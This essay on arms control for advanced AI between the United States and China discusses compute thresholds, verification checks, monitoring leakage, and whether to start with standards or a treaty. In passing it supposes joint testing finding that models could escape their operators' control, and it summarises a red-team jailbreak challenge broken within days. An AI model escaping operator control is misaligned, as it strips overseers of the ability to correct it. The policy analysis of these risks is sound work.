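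Better facts can also make rivals less likely to agree. In the example above, two countries that each believe they have an even chance of winning will both prefer restraint. If a joint test then convinces them that one has an 80 per cent chance, that country may no longer prefer restraint. Daley similarly thinks a warning agreement is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

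Governments could reduce this problem by measuring how likely accidents are and whether each side keeps its promises, rather than who is ahead. But many tests measure danger and advantage at once. A model's score on a hacking test indicates both how much harm it could do and how useful it would be to its owner's armed forces.

A joint finding that surprised both governments would help show whether ignorance or opposed interests had been preventing an agreement. Suppose American and Chinese testers both found that a widely used type of model could escape its operators' control. If neither government then changed its rules or its negotiating position, ignorance was probably not the obstacle.

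### Is there anything stable enough to measure?

AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", according to *AI Dialogue with China* by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The institute argues that a model's parameter count is a weak indicator of its capability, and that outsiders couldn't tell a research programme that kept to a treaty from one that broke it.

Most proposals would count training compute rather than parameters. Daley defends compute as a near-term measure because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, all of which leave evidence before the model is finished. He doesn't expect the measure to last, since models can gain abilities from extra computing after training. Naval tonnage wasn't a very good measure either, but the treaty that used it stopped the battleship race for more than a decade.

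Negotiators can close some of the gaps in a compute limit. Scher and colleagues would add a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. DeepSeek's conversion of V3 into the reasoning model R1 added only about 5 per cent to V3's total compute. If the chips worked at the same rate for both, the conversion used roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the lower limit would have prohibited it.

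A measure lasts long enough if the parties can revise it faster than it becomes inaccurate. They could check whether compute meets this standard by testing models trained with known amounts of it every six months. If models just below the threshold kept gaining a dangerous ability between rounds, compute would not be a suitable basis for limits, though it might still help the parties decide which data centres to monitor.

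### What rivals would give away

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas where rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They ask whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do harm. They judge research on verification mechanisms and on shared protocols to be less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

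Verification mechanisms confirm claims that somebody has already made, such as how much compute went into a training run. Improving them is unlikely to make anybody's model more capable. The work still has dangers. Designing a tamper-proof device for a chip could require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner might hide a flaw in the device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find such flaws.

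Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident or assessing a model's risks. They mostly record what all the parties already know, so there is less to leak. A shared definition of an AI incident would fall into this category.

Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier because a partner could use it for something else or tamper with it. Evaluations are risky because good testers know how to bring out a model's full abilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it.

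Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement rather than an experiment, and they didn't compare how useful each area would be. That omission matters most for evaluations. Rivals can safely share tests for biased or false answers, but an agreement on advanced AI would more likely depend on tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are the hardest to share. The Network has concentrated on joint testing among countries that are mostly friendly, so its methods might need some changes to suit rivals.

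Routine checks on treaty compliance would raise the same problem. Scher and colleagues describe many ways to find chips and monitor how people use them. Other writers have considered what else each check might reveal.

| Check | What it could establish | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Where the largest data centres are | Little that rivals can't already see |
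| Chip makers' sales records | Who bought how many chips | Purchases for secret government work |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a building holds | Its security systems and weak points |
| Logs of chip use | Whether a training run was above the limit | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable its chips are |
| Tests of the finished model | What the model can do | Techniques for getting more out of it |

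A monitor could learn still more by combining sources. Daley gives the example of matching a laboratory's compliance reports with its power use, hiring and publications to work out when its next model is due. Across a whole country, a monitor might learn how much computing power the government could mobilise in a crisis and which sites do military work, so even an honest government would have reason to refuse monitoring.

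Daley's answer is a requirement he calls filterability. The checking system should separate the information needed to check compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side see what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, placed similar limits on photography. Bucknall and colleagues note that the aircraft could carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft before the flight. AI is harder to filter because even a yes-or-no answer about a training run reveals more when a monitor receives one every week for two years.

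Governments could test this premise before negotiating. They could run a proposed system on a few data centres for several months, then ask skilled analysts what they could infer from its output. If the analysts could reconstruct a laboratory's schedule from the permitted reports and public sources, the system would need to disclose less. If it then disclosed too little to detect a forbidden run, the premise would be false for that system. Daley warns that no such safeguard can control what intelligence agencies work out from their own sources.

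### Twenty years of seismology and four-month doublings

The seismic experts began work in 1976, and governments adopted the treaty that used their system in 1996. AI is advancing too quickly for a process nearly that long. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated in May and June 2026 that the length of task models can complete had recently doubled about every four months. The Network took about 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance document. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks when the Network was founded, they would have been able to complete 32-hour tasks by the time the document appeared. If an ISO standard took three years, task length would double nine times in that period, increasing by a factor of 512.

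Tests can become outdated even faster than standards. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. This happened 14 months after launch, whereas the seismologists needed 20 months for their first report. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

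However, the 20 years that seismology took are a poor guide to how long technical work has to take. The experts published their basic design in 1978, and governments didn't start to negotiate the treaty until 1994. Much of that time was spent waiting for a political opening. The work could go quickly when people were in a hurry. In 1986, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan about two months after signing an agreement with their Soviet colleagues.

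Some parts of the work also stay useful longer than others. A rule that testers must record every setting will still make sense in ten years, even if today's test questions are worthless by next summer. Daley wants joint testing in short cycles that the parties can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or with each country running the same trial on its own. The premise about timing would hold if a cycle could reliably produce a usable method before advances in the models made it obsolete.

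Monitoring has to be fast too. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ operations, in about seven hours, and would match the training compute of Llama 3.1 in 11 days. Inspectors who came once a year would discover such a run long after the developer had finished and copied the model. Daley points out that the other side would then learn what had happened, but too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

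### China's absence from the Network

China is not a member of the Network, so the governments that most need a common measurement are not developing one together there. The American member's stated aim in taking part is to counter "authoritarian influence", which gives Beijing little reason to adopt the results. If China develops its own tests, China and the United States could each arrive at a treaty negotiation with a standard that the other had no part in writing.

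A country that is absent at the start can still join later. The Soviet Union missed the seismic experts' first session but joined within months. However, that group worked for a disarmament conference that included both blocs, whereas the Network has no such link to China.

Other routes are already open. Both countries vote in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, have members on the UN's scientific panel and have started a bilateral dialogue. Researchers cooperate far more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, American researchers' foreign co-authors have most often come from China since 2017, when it overtook Britain.

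Wasil and colleagues suggest another incentive. The agencies that enforce the nuclear and chemical treaties also help their members with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, and an AI agreement could similarly give its members access to safe applications. This might attract countries with little AI of their own, but it would probably be a weak incentive for China, which already has plenty.

The two governments could start modestly, with a model whose parameters anyone can download. An American and a Chinese institute could each test the same copy, much as chemical laboratories analyse identical samples, without giving the other access to a secret model. They could begin with tests that reveal no sensitive methods. The exercise would show whether the institutes' scores agree and, just as importantly, whether both governments would allow it and let the institutes investigate any differences.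 If they refused something this harmless, monitoring each other's data centres would not yet be feasible.

### Starting with standards

Governments can begin standards work without agreeing on any limits. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argues that standards bodies could build trust between states and laboratories and provide a framework for later agreements. These bodies have procedures that favour technical arguments, and they are used to building consensus among experts who initially disagree. A company that publicly commits to a standard also tells competitors something about its practices without giving them access to its laboratory.

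Standards can spread widely even though they are voluntary. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Governments can require the software they buy to meet standards, and large companies can require the same of their suppliers. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, a standard for managing environmental impact, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per site.

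Cihon also recognises the limits of this approach. ISO 14001 did not solve the world's larger environmental problems. Companies readily adopt a standard when it helps them sell something, but they have little commercial reason to adopt one for the safety of basic research, where some of the gravest risks from advanced AI might arise. The trade rules also don't cover fundamental research, and they let a country depart from a standard for urgent national security reasons.

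His historical evidence is thinner than his account of how standards spread. He cites the nuclear test bans and environmental agreements as cases where early agreement on definitions or measurements led to enforceable rules. His specific example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. But that was a treaty between governments, so it better supports starting with a framework convention than starting in a standards committee.

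### Starting with a treaty

Scher and colleagues would write the limits first and adjust them as knowledge improved. In their draft, the United States and China form an executive council in which each has a veto. A technical body tests models trained within the limits and uses the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. If delay would endanger security, the body's head can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

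This handles slow amendments better than most treaties do, since the first response could take a day. But if American and Chinese officials read the same test results differently, either side can still let an emergency limit lapse. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has the same weakness because it decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

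Finke would also impose a compute limit at once, but would leave the conditions for relaxing it until later. The Vienna Convention left the limits themselves until later, but Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to wait. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters.

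Both plans mostly postpone measurement problems rather than avoid them. To relax Finke's limit, the parties would have to agree that AI had become safe enough, and there is no established test for that. Finke describes an AI system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts to make it give harmful answers to all ten questions in a test. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A long period without accidents would also be weak evidence of safety, because the treaty might have prevented them by holding back development. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

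The R Street Institute advises governments to favour crisis channels, voluntary norms and continued dialogue over signed agreements. It warns that a treaty can hurt the countries that honour it in two ways. Another party can leave, as Japan did when it quit the naval treaties and built without limits after its former partners had spent years designing their fleets to fit the rules. A party can also stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

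The naval example is weaker than it looks, because one country's notice ended the Washington treaty's limits for everybody two years later, so the other countries weren't still bound when Japan became free of them. The biological example is strong, but that convention had no inspections, and the usual remedy is better verification. The R Street Institute also tells negotiators to avoid "verifiable metrics", which makes sense if agreed metrics tend to lead to limits. But avoiding them also leaves governments without the tools to find out whether an AI treaty could work better than the biological one.

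### Doing both together

Governments could also negotiate while experts test the measurements, as they did in the last stage of the nuclear test ban talks. Although Scher and colleagues want strict limits as soon as possible, they also sketch a gradual path. The two governments would begin by researching verification and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the ban only after these steps, while testing ways to verify how each side used its chips.

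The three orders differ most in what remains if governments stop agreeing halfway.

| Order | What governments have early on | What they have if talks stall | Who might want to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards first | Common terms, tests and reporting rules | Useful methods but no limits | Anyone who opposes limits |
| Treaty first, with adjustable annexes | Limits with provisional figures | Limits that may no longer fit the technology | Anyone who prefers the existing limits to new ones |
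| Both together | Joint trials and a draft treaty | Methods, and perhaps a working monitoring system | Anyone who can make doubts about the trials an excuse to stop negotiating |

A treaty's expiry date can change who gains from delay. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, and its limits stay unless the council agrees to relax them, so a government that wants to keep them can refuse. Finke's agreement lasts five years, so a government that wants the limits gone can block every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Starting with a treaty requires the most political will up front, which Scher and colleagues accept doesn't yet exist. Standards work is much easier to start, but a government can join it with no intention of going further.

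### Delay and national advantage

Standards work might give governments a respectable reason to delay setting limits. The troop talks in Vienna offer some support for this, since NATO refused for years to discuss withdrawals without an agreed count. Delay could be much more harmful for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that, as training methods improve, the size above which inspectors must monitor a group of chips has to fall threefold each year to keep the same level of assurance, leaving more groups to monitor each year. If the right threshold is 16 chips today, it will be about five in a year and two in two years. Rules that now affect only organisations with expensive equipment would then begin to affect individuals with powerful computers.

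Still, people who want strict limits don't have to oppose measurement work. Scher and colleagues themselves recommend that governments start tracking chips now, fund trials of verification, and work with China on standards for evaluating biological and similar risks. The delay comes from postponing limits until the measurements are finished. Governments could guard against this by setting a date on which a provisional limit takes effect, even if experts haven't agreed on a better one.

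Countries clearly do use standards for their own advantage to some extent. Reynolds recommends international benchmarks partly because they would let the United States shape global rules and counter China's influence. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies pushed through telecommunications standards that suited them, and how China then used trade rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign firms. They consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

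A standard can favor one country and still be useful to the others. The naval treaty's definition of a ton suited some fleets better than others, but all five powers accepted it because they wanted the limits. Bias is a greater danger when one government writes a test alone and presents it to its rivals as neutral science. American and Chinese experts could reduce this danger by choosing the tests together, trying them on models from both countries and publishing how much each choice changed the results.

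Self-interest can even help produce an agreement. Cihon recalls that after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global agreement so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules. An AI company already subject to strict standards at home might do the same, provided it believed inspectors could tell whether its foreign competitors were complying.
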